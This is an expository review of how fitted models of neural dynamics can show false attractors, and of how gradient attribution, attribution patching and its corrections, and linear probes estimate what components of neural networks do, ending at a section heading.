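In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a model can distinguish two circuits that both keep a running total of an input. Both circuits are linear, and the state z of each follows τ·dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu, where τ is the time constant of a unit on its own, J is the matrix of connections, and bu is the input.

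In the line attractor, J has one eigenvalue, λ, close to 1. Activity along its eigenvector excites itself almost strongly enough to cancel its decay, which gives a time constant of τ/(1 − λ). In the feedforward chain, each stage passes its signal to the next and then decays without exciting itself, so the memory lasts for about τ times the number of stages. A stage can be a pattern of activity spread over many neurons, which makes the chain hard to see in recordings. The chain's J is highly non-normal, and all its eigenvalues are zero.

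Suppose τ is 0.1 seconds. An eigenvalue of 0.98 gives a time constant of 0.1/0.02, or 5 seconds. A chain of 50 stages also holds a signal for about 50 × 0.1 = 5 seconds. The two circuits forget differently, as the total activity after a brief pulse into the line attractor or the first stage of the chain shows:

| Time after the pulse | Left in the line attractor | Left in the chain |
|---|---|---|
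| 1 s | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 s | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 5 s | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 7.5 s | 0.22 | 0.001 |

Qian and colleagues simulated a 500-neuron version of each circuit and fitted a linear model with five internal dimensions to the activity of 5% of the neurons. Their chain had extra connections between one end and every other stage, which concentrated its activity in a few dimensions, as in the line attractor, but its eigenvalues were still all zero. Both fitted models reproduced the recorded activity extremely well.

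They then applied a line-attractor score that Nair and colleagues had introduced, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest. A score above 1 counts as evidence of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest. The real line attractor, with one eigenvalue of 0.999 and the rest at 0.2, would score 9.6. The real chain would score 0, because all its time constants are equal.

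This happens because a small model cannot contain a long chain. Five stages at 0.1 seconds each can hold a signal for only about half a second, so a five-dimensional model needs a large eigenvalue to reproduce a longer memory. Recording every neuron would not necessarily help, because researchers commonly choose the smallest number of dimensions that captures most of the variation in the data. For these two circuits, that would be at most two dimensions.

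Qian and colleagues also calculated what a fit converges to when noise drives all the units and the recording is very long. If only the last few stages of a chain are visible, the fitted matrix has the correct connections among them, plus a false connection from the first visible stage to itself. The strength of this connection approaches 1 as the hidden part of the chain gets longer. This stage varies slowly because the hidden stages feed it a slow signal, but the model can only produce that slowness through self-excitation. If the recording covers just the last stage of a 500-stage chain, their formula gives a fitted eigenvalue of 0.96. For a stage whose own time constant τ is 0.1 seconds, that eigenvalue corresponds to a time constant of 2.5 seconds.

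This failure comes from non-normal connectivity combined with a model that covers too few of the circuit's dimensions. Nonlinearity plays no part, since the circuits and the models are all linear. Qian and colleagues prove that when the connectivity is normal, a long recording of only some neurons never makes the slowest time constant look longer than it is. A true line attractor still looks like one when only 5% of its neurons are recorded.

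The fitted matrix is itself wrong here, so analyzing it more carefully would not reveal the chain. This differs from the mistake of summarizing a non-normal matrix by its eigenvalues, which looking at the full matrix would correct.

### False attractors in nonlinear models

Qian and colleagues then repeated the test with tanh units and low-rank connections, which transmit activity along only a few directions. When all activity is zero, the Jacobian of such a network is J − I, where I is the identity matrix. If an eigenvalue of J has a real part greater than 1, this silent state is unstable, and some other lasting activity must replace it.

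The original network had no such eigenvalue, but a model fitted to 10% of its neurons had two. As a result, the model had a limit cycle (an oscillation that continues forever without input), which the original network lacked. Models fitted to 5% of the neurons in similar networks had false stable fixed points or lacked real ones.

Saturation allows these larger errors, though it is not their original cause. An eigenvalue above 1 would make activity in a linear model grow without limit and ruin the fit to the data, but activity in a tanh model levels off, so the fit can still look good. All four fitting methods the researchers tried gave the wrong attractors, and adding 200 units to represent the unrecorded neurons did not fix this.

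*CORNN* (2023), which introduced one of those methods, used it to fit a model to some of the units of a network with a real attractor resembling a limit cycle. The model correctly reproduced the network's response to a distracting input that had not occurred during training. The same method can thus recover a real attractor or produce a false one, and a good match to ordinary activity does not show which has happened. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025), a set of simulated test cases for such models, likewise warns that accurate reconstruction of activity can be an unreliable sign of correct dynamics.

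### What remains of an imperfect line attractor

An older objection is that line attractors seem unable to exist in a brain, where connections change constantly. A line of exact fixed points needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and almost any change to the weights destroys the line.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, answer that the part that matters for memory survives. Their simplest example has two ReLU units that inhibit each other:

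dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ReLU(1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + ReLU(1 − x₁)

Every state in which x₁ and x₂ are at least zero and add up to 1 is a fixed point, so the circuit can store any value between 0 and 1. If the constant in the first equation rises from 1 to 1.01, the line of fixed points disappears, and the state eventually ends up at x₁ = 1.01 and x₂ = 0. But x₁ − x₂ changes by only 0.01 per unit of time, so the state takes about 200 units to drift from one end of the old line to the other. A disturbance away from the line shrinks to 37% of its size in half a unit. For tasks that last a few units of time, the circuit works almost as well as before.

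The Jacobian around the line has eigenvalues of 0 and −2 both before and after the change. These eigenvalues describe how disturbances fade but not the constant drift, so fixed-point analysis also has to report q.

Ságodi and colleagues apply a general theorem to show that this is typical. If a bounded, smooth attractor of this kind draws in nearby states quickly, a small enough change leaves a surface of the same shape that still attracts them. The drift along the surface slows in proportion as the change gets smaller. They also show that, conversely, a network with a sufficiently slow surface of this kind is close to one with an exact attractor. In a six-unit model of how fruit flies track their heading, random changes to the weights replaced a continuous ring of fixed points with between 2 and 12 separate ones, but the ring-shaped surface remained.

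These results support the use of slow points and suggest that we can learn little about a network's short-term memory from its exact number of fixed points. But they don't justify fitting a line attractor to a feedforward chain, which has no slow surface to preserve because activity in every stage decays at the same fast rate.

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) fit curved surfaces, rather than flat ones, that are tangent to the eigenvectors at a fixed point, along with nonlinear equations for motion on those surfaces. They use these models to define line and ring attractors exactly.

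### Perturbing the circuit

A line attractor and a feedforward chain respond differently to direct perturbation of their neurons. In the line attractor with an eigenvalue of 0.98, the part of the perturbation along the line fades with a time constant of 5 seconds, and the rest fades quickly. In the 50-stage chain, the effect lasts about 5 seconds if the perturbation is applied to the first stage, about 2.5 seconds if applied to the middle, and 0.1 seconds if applied to the last. Qian and colleagues therefore regard direct perturbation as the obvious way to confirm an attractor, though they leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target it.

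They point to two such experiments, both using light to control neurons. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) perturbed the motor cortex of monkeys and compared the responses with fitted models' predictions. Models with unrestricted connections did not readily predict the responses, while those with low-rank connections captured how quickly the activity returned to its usual few dimensions. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) perturbed the hypothalamus of mice to test a proposed line attractor there, and titled their paper *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Such experiments are a stronger test than a fit to undisturbed activity, because the rival mechanisms can predict different responses to a perturbation.

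Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* that perturbations solve only part of the problem. They distinguish two reasons why a fitted model can be wrong. Several mechanisms may produce the same recordings, which interventions can resolve, or the model may be unable to represent the true mechanism, which calls for a more flexible model. Nejatbakhsh and Wang's linear method, published in 2025, addressed only the first of these problems.

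In the new method, each intervention sets some of the model's internal variables from outside and cuts their dependence on the past. Tolle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, data from such interventions determine the variables, except for their order, scale and zero point, and the dynamics that govern them. One condition is that, for every pair of variables, some intervention affects exactly one of them.

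They tested the method on three simulated decision-making circuits. The first decays to a single resting state, the second is a line attractor, and the third has two separate stable states. From data with interventions, a linear model recovered the first two but merged the two stable states of the third into one. A linear system cannot have two isolated stable states, so more data would not have helped. This failure, unlike the one with the feedforward chain, comes from nonlinearity. A nonlinear model recovered all three circuits, but when fitted to data without interventions, it also failed to reproduce the transitions between the two stable states.

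The nonlinear model also did better on real recordings. In the prefrontal cortex of a macaque, its advantage in forecasting activity was clearest on trials with electrical stimulation. In an epilepsy patient, Tolle and colleagues withheld all data from one stimulation site and then predicted the responses to it. The nonlinear model's predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. This was a single patient, and the site was only 3.5 mm from one used in training, so it is unclear how well the method would predict responses to stimulation farther from the training sites.

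In simulations of the circuit with two stable states, a model's accuracy in reconstructing activity it was given stayed near the maximum even when its dynamics were wrong. How accurately it predicted activity from the starting state alone was a much better guide to whether its dynamics were right. Increasing the number of interventions from zero to about 600 raised the recovery of the true dynamics from near chance to near perfect. Varying the strength of the pulses helped more than varying their timing. Pulses of fixed strength at regular intervals, which are typical of existing experiments, gave the worst results.

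## Gradient estimates of what a component does, from 2013

Researchers mostly used derivatives in recurrent networks to describe how a state changes over time, but in image classifiers and language models they have mostly used them to estimate how much each input or internal component contributes to an output. These estimates use the gradient at a starting point to predict the effect of a finite change, so they fail when that gradient is unlike the gradients along the rest of the path.

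### A zero slope after a change that mattered

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied saliency maps to image classifiers in 2013. These maps shade each pixel by the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to that pixel. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) point out in *RelP* that a saliency map shows how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the input. Readers can easily mistake this sensitivity for what the prediction depends on.

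A gradient can miss an input's effect, as it does for the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would give x a score of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, also gives zero.

Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the true change in output, which is 1. For a single variable, this method always gives the true change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

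The attribution depends on the baseline. Starting from 1.5 instead of 0 gives an attribution of 0, which is correct for that comparison. With several inputs, the attributions add up to the total change, but the method must divide any joint effect among the inputs. If the output is the product of two inputs that both start at zero, each is attributed half the output, even though setting either one back to zero would remove all of it.

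A computer also has to approximate the average from a limited number of points, each of which takes a forward pass to run the network and a backward pass to get the gradient. In the example, five points at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 give 1.2 instead of 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calculates how much compute the method needs for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Using ten points per head takes 10,240 backward passes for every prompt, or about 25 days on one graphics processor for a typical task. Patching each head and rerunning the model would take only 1,024 forward passes per prompt and give the exact effects.

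A version that needs less compute moves all the components along their lines together, so ten points take ten passes in total. But the resulting scores include interactions between components, so they no longer estimate the effect of patching one component alone.

### Attribution patching and its first test

Suppose a is a component's activation on one prompt and a + δ is its activation on a contrasting prompt. If M is a measure of the model's behavior, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, then activation patching measures

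Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates it as

Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·δ.

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient of M with respect to the activation. Estimating effects this way can take far less computation than running real patches. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, far too many to patch one by one.

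The choice of M can make every estimate zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions differ from the original's. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is zero for every component. Syed et al. used task-specific scores instead.

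Syed and colleagues then compared the estimates with the effects of real patches in a small attention-only transformer that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, and they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

That conclusion needs care, because scatter alone lowers the slope of a fitted line. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so two equally spread sets of scores would produce a slope close to the observed 0.53 even with no general overestimate. Individual connections give better evidence. For the largest outliers, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation from one value to the other and found that M changed quickly at first and then leveled off, so the slope at the start overestimated the whole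 change.

Despite these errors, the method was good at finding circuits, the small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. On two of three tasks, it did better than a slower algorithm based on real patches at recovering the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. It did this by keeping the connections with the highest estimates, so the estimates could be inaccurate as long as they ranked the important connections above the rest. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits were imperfect.

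### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate every component's effect, then patched the components with the largest estimates. Overestimates do little harm because the real patch exposes them, but a component whose effect is underestimated may never be checked. The researchers found two causes of such underestimates.

Gradient estimates can be far too small when attention is saturated, meaning that one token already gets nearly all the weight. An attention head scores each token by comparing a query vector from the token receiving information with a key vector from the token that may supply it. Suppose two tokens have scores of 6 and 0, and patching the first token's key lowers its score to −6. That token's attention weight falls by 0.995, but the slope at the starting point gives an estimate of only 0.030. In Pythia-12B, many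 of the important components that attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot.

The remedy is to recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for what follows. The estimate is then the true change in the attention weights times the gradient with respect to those weights. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes. The same approach is exact for the gate y = x·σ(g) with x = 3, because y is linear in σ(g). As g goes from −6 to 6, σ(g) changes by 0.995, and multiplying by the gradient of 3 gives the true change in y, 2.985.

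The other cause is cancellation, which happens when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The gradient is fairly accurate for each path, but a small error in one is large compared with the total.

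To reduce these misses, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They scale the average up slightly to make up for the zero from the component's own layer. Suppose the model has ten layers and one of them carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The scaled average is 0.12. It won't always be this close to the true 0.10, but it would be large enough for the component to be tested with a real patch.

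In models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than every alternative that did not build on it, and recomputing the softmax helped further. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt. Neither change guarantees that the method finds every important component, so the researchers also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

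### A ratio in place of a slope

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit for the output backward through a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as taking the gradient through a replacement model that computes the same outputs but has a different backward pass.

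For the SiLU function, x·σ(x), the rule holds σ(x) at its current value, so the coefficient is the output divided by the input. At x = −1.28, where the function has its minimum, the slope is zero but the coefficient is 0.22. If x then goes to 0, the predicted change is 0.28, which is exact. If x goes to 3, the predicted change is 0.93, but the true change is 3.14. The coefficient is the slope of a straight line from the current point to the origin, so it reliably estimates the effect of removing an activation but not of replacing it with an arbitrary value. Other rules hold the size constant in each normalization and halve the gradient wherever two signals multiply.

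Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on indirect object identification. In this task, a model has to complete, for example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs, and the outputs of the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

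| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.006 → 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Gradient estimates failed almost completely on MLP outputs in GPT-2, and RelP fixed this. The gains were smaller for attention, and the estimates remained poor throughout in Qwen2-7B. Nanda had already warned about the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which acts as an extension of the model's initial token vectors, and about the residual stream, where large activations pass through normalization.

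A high correlation shows that the estimates are in proportion to the true effects, but all of them could still be too large or too small. No theorem guarantees that RelP's coefficients are accurate, even for tiny changes, because they are not the network's slopes. The case for RelP is empirical, and Jafari and colleagues note that users have to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

### Redundant attention scores

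*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a case in which something the model relies on can have both a small gradient and a small effect when patched exactly. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and a third token almost no weight. The first two tokens each supply the value 1, and the third supplies 0. If either of the first two attention scores is removed, the softmax shifts its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. Removing both scores changes the output to 0.

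The formula for the gradient shows why it vanishes. If sⱼ is the weight on token j and gⱼ is the slope of the output z in that weight, then the slope in the score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

When all the tokens with substantial weight supply the same information, the differences gⱼ − gₖ between them are zero, so only tokens with almost no weight contribute to the sum.

The linearization is accurate here, since changing one score has little effect, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the scores don't matter. Edin and colleagues found such redundancy in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset.

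Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) is a method for estimating the effect of changing several scores together. On the backward pass, it divides the scores by 2 before applying the softmax, which evens out the weights. With scores of 6, 6 and 0, this gives the third token more influence on the gradient. Lowering both 6s to −6 reduces the output by 0.99. Ordinary gradients predict a reduction of 0.015 for the two changes together, and the softened softmax predicts 0.14, which is about ten times larger but still far too small. In Llama-3.2-1B, the softened gradients tracked the measured joint effects better than ordinary ones did.

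GIM also freezes normalization and halves gradients at products. Edin and colleagues justify the halving with a query and a key that both depend on the same input. For example, if the query is 4 times the input and the key is 5 times the input, an input of 3 gives a product of 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient times the input gives 360, because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key. Halving gives the exact answer here, but they acknowledge that it is wrong if only one factor changes.

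These two modifications contributed more than the softmax change. In one test, GIM ranked the words in a yes-or-no question by their importance to Gemma-2-2B, and the researchers measured how much the prediction worsened when they removed the top-ranked words. The full method scored 0.59. Without the softened softmax it scored 0.53, without frozen normalization 0.37, and without halving 0.09. In several other models and datasets, dropping the softened softmax made no difference or helped slightly. Redundant scores are common, but correcting for them accounts for only a small part of GIM's advantage.

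### Adding curvature to the estimate

Zhang and Wang asked how far off a given attribution-patching estimate is likely to be. They expand the true effect as a Taylor series:

Δ = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes as each entry of the activation changes, so the second term measures curvature in the direction of the patch. Φ is the remainder. If H changes at a rate of at most L₃ between the original and patched activations, |Φ| is at most L₃|δ|³/6.

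The second-order correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate. The Hessian H would be too large to store for a big model, but the correction needs only its product with δ. A computer can get this product by calculating the gradient, taking its dot product with δ and differentiating the result. This takes about three times as long as a single backward pass.

The same term yields a reliability score:

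R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

It compares the size of the correction with the size of the original estimate. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means curvature could change it completely.

If one correction is not enough, the multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps. It takes a fresh gradient and curvature at the start of each step and adds up the results. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The gate with x = 3 shows how this works:

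| Estimate of the change in y | g from −3 to 3 | g from −6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Second-order | 3.02 | 0.62 |
| Second-order in five steps | 2.77 | 2.97 |
| True change | 2.72 | 2.99 |
| Reliability score at the start | 2.7 | 6.0 |

For the smaller move, one curvature correction raises the estimate from less than a third of the true change to 11% above it. For the larger move, the corrected estimate still misses about four-fifths of the change. At g = −6 the slope and curvature are both tiny, so neither indicates how steep the gate becomes near zero. More steps help because they sample the steep part, but the improvement is not smooth. Two steps give 4.68 and three give 2.61. Ten gradients without curvature terms take the same number of backward passes as five corrected steps and give 2.98.

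The score correctly flags both moves, but it can miss a large error. The logistic function is steepest at g = 0, where its curvature is zero, so the reliability score for a move from there to g = 6 is 0, although the first-order estimate is three times the true change. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope and curvature are both zero at x = 2. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite when the estimate is zero, so they would flag x, but the second-order correction would also be zero.

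### How well the correction works, by model

For each task, Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks were indirect object identification, completing facts, and a "greater-than" task, in which the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
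|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
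| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

On the indirect-object task, five steps removed at least about 80% of the error in three of the five models tested, and about 60% in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, while five steps reduced it slightly. No method helped much on the factual task.

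Integrated gradients on a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on the Pythia-410M indirect-object task the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Too few points therefore cannot explain the error. The change that the gradients are computed for may differ from the one that the patch makes.

Errors were much smaller for typical heads. The median error across all heads was between 4% and 8% in four models, and one correction reduced it to about 1% or less. The larger errors on the top five matter more because researchers build their explanations from those heads. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated names in the indirect-object task. Its true effect of 0.77 ranks seventh among 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.17 and ranked it 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. Without the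 correction, someone who kept only the top 20 heads would have left it out of the explanation.

The reliability score detects most large errors but also flags many sound estimates. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with little compute, flagging the doubtful ones and correcting only those. However, the score already contains the one-step correction, since its numerator is twice the second-order term, so anyone who has calculated the score can apply that correction without extra compute. The score is more useful for deciding which components should get a multi-step correction or a real patch.

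The method's speed also depends on handling all components at once. Computing the second-order correction separately for each head would take longer than patching that head. Zhang and Wang instead multiply H by the changes in all components together and read off each component's share. That share includes the component's interactions with every other component as well as its own curvature, so at scale the method doesn't strictly estimate each component's isolated effect.

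### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the network after the patched component, not in the component's own activation function. They compared the curvature of M with respect to a neuron's input with the curvature of the neuron's activation function alone. Across three model families, the curvature of M was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature as the correction gave errors above 750%.

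These figures show that the simple local correction doesn't work, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. If a neuron turns its input z into an output a = f(z), the curvature of M with respect to z is

M′(a)·f″(z) + M″(a)·f′(z)².

The first term is the activation function's curvature multiplied by the effect of the neuron's output on M. This effect varies in size and sign between neurons, and Zhang and Wang omit it from their local correction, ½f″(z)δ². The two curvatures could therefore be uncorrelated even if everything after the neuron were linear. In the gate, the curvature of y in g is three times that of the logistic function because x = 3, and it would have the opposite sign if x were −3.

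Their other results suggest that for neurons, most of the error comes from the activation function. On Pythia-410M, the typical error was 35% when they took the gradient at the neurons' inputs and 4% when they took it at the outputs. Patching a neuron's input to its value on the other prompt has the same true effect as patching its output, so the extra error at the inputs comes from linearizing the activation function. One second-order correction at the inputs reduced the error to 12%, which is still higher than the error at the outputs. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen outputs for this reason. As with recomputing the softmax, it is better to calculate a simple nonlinearity exactly than to approximate its curvature.

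Zhang and Wang's explanation is more convincing for attention heads and the residual stream. The values they patched there don't go through an activation function of their own, so any curvature has to come from later layers.

### Accurate effects and useful circuits

Zhang and Wang applied the same top-five measure to GIM and found that GIM did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The exception was GPT-2 on the greater-than task. On indirect objects in GPT-2, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. This is unsurprising because GIM is designed to estimate joint effects, while the measure compares its estimates with the effects of patching single heads.

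The ranking reverses when the goal is to find a circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures how much of a behavior survives as researchers keep more or fewer of the top-ranked connections. In tests by Edin and colleagues, random choices averaged 0.27, attribution patching 0.93, integrated gradients 1.56 and GIM 2.13. Zhang and Wang ran their multi-step correction on six of the same combinations. It beat attribution patching in all six, but GIM's published scores are higher in five and equal in the sixth. The two teams ran their tests separately, so small differences mean little.

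A circuit consists of many connections that work together, so the most accurate estimates of their isolated effects do not necessarily identify the best circuit. Edin and colleagues choose between joint and isolated effects according to the causal question. The joint effect is relevant if a change would alter several interacting scores, and the isolated effect if it would alter only one. GIM assumes that every change alters all the interacting scores, which may be false for a particular input.

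### Learning the errors from a few real patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use finite interventions to correct the estimates without needing to know which nonlinearity caused the errors. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the researchers patch a small representative sample of components, take the median error and add it to the estimates for all the unpatched components. They use the rest of their budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

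With 256 patches per layer on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the median error came from the components with the largest estimates, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Both approaches identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so the correction made the estimates more accurate but did not improve the identification of the top neurons.

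Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For prompts about facts, Zhang and colleagues learned each attention head's average error on some prompts and used it to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on others. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. For prompts about indirect objects, the same procedure increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured heads mainly on prompts with large estimates, where the errors were not typical.

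### Robot-control models

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested attribution patching on two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", replacing words with synonyms or deleting the text. They restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted movement and the one in a recorded demonstration.

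The effects estimated by attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with the true effects in GR00T N1.7, so the estimates were nearly right. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In π0.5, attribution patching disagreed most with real patches on reversed directions. In four layers, it predicted that restoring the original activation would leave the loss almost unchanged or raise it by up to 0.0013, but the real patches lowered the loss by between 0.05 and 0.35. A researcher relying on the gradient would have concluded that these layers contribute almost nothing to following a direction, although restoring any one of them made the predicted movement noticeably more accurate.

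Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be responsible, but they did not test this. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they are not the whole problem. Agreement on the order of the layers improved more, from 0.097 to 0.251. GR00T N1.7 passes the instruction to the part that plans movements through separate attention layers, while π0.5 processes both together in shared attention layers. The experiment can't show whether this difference explains why the gradient worked in one model and failed in the other, because it covered only two models and they also differ in other ways.

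## Linear probes and subspace interventions, from 2016

Gradients can estimate how much a component matters, but not what information it carries. To identify that information, researchers usually look for directions in the activations, assuming that a network stores each concept along one direction. They read these directions with linear probes, which Alain and Bengio introduced in 2016, and test them by swapping the activations along a direction between two inputs. Both methods can mislead researchers about how a network works, even an entirely linear one.

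### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the belief that networks store concepts as directions. In one version, stated in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), every concept has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. A probe can then detect a concept by measuring how far the activation extends along that concept's vector.

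In 2023, Beren Millidge argued in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* that a linear description fits nearly everything inside a network. The evidence was circumstantial. People could blend images by moving in straight lines inside an image generator, merge fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, and often remove a concept by erasing a subspace. Millidge guessed that networks represent features about 90% linearly, but called that number completely uncalibrated.

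The argument is about what networks store, since Millidge agreed that the path from input to output is clearly nonlinear. In the gate y = x·σ(g), a network could store both x and g perfectly as directions and still multiply x by σ(g). Probes would read both values correctly, but a Jacobian computed with the gate closed would mispredict the output when the gate opens.

One reader of the post suggested that linear storage might be common because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Their vectors therefore overlap slightly, and a linear readout should suffer less from this interference than a strongly nonlinear one. Another reader pointed to experiments in which nonlinear traces of a concept survived attempts to erase it. Millidge wrote that the argument could fail mainly because people may only be able to recognize linear features and so never notice the others.

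### Training a probe and checking what it learned

Probes for the board game Othello show the procedure. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a probe for a transformer whose activations have 512 entries. The board has 64 squares, each of which can be in three states, so the probe multiplies the activation by 512 × 192 weights to get three scores per square. Researchers train such a probe in four steps:

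1. They run the network, with its weights fixed, on many games and save the activations at one layer together with the true boards.
2. They turn the three scores for each square into probabilities with a softmax.
3. They adjust the probe's weights to raise the probability of the true state.
4. They measure the probe's accuracy on games that they left out of training.

This probe has nearly 100,000 weights, so it could learn much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. A researcher gives the same inputs arbitrary labels and trains the probe again. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on the real labels and 65% on the arbitrary ones, and a nonlinear probe scores 97% and 90%. The nonlinear probe is more accurate, but most of its accuracy could come from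 memorizing labels.

Researchers have also limited the complexity of probes or penalized it when scoring them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the field never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

### Othello with the wrong labels

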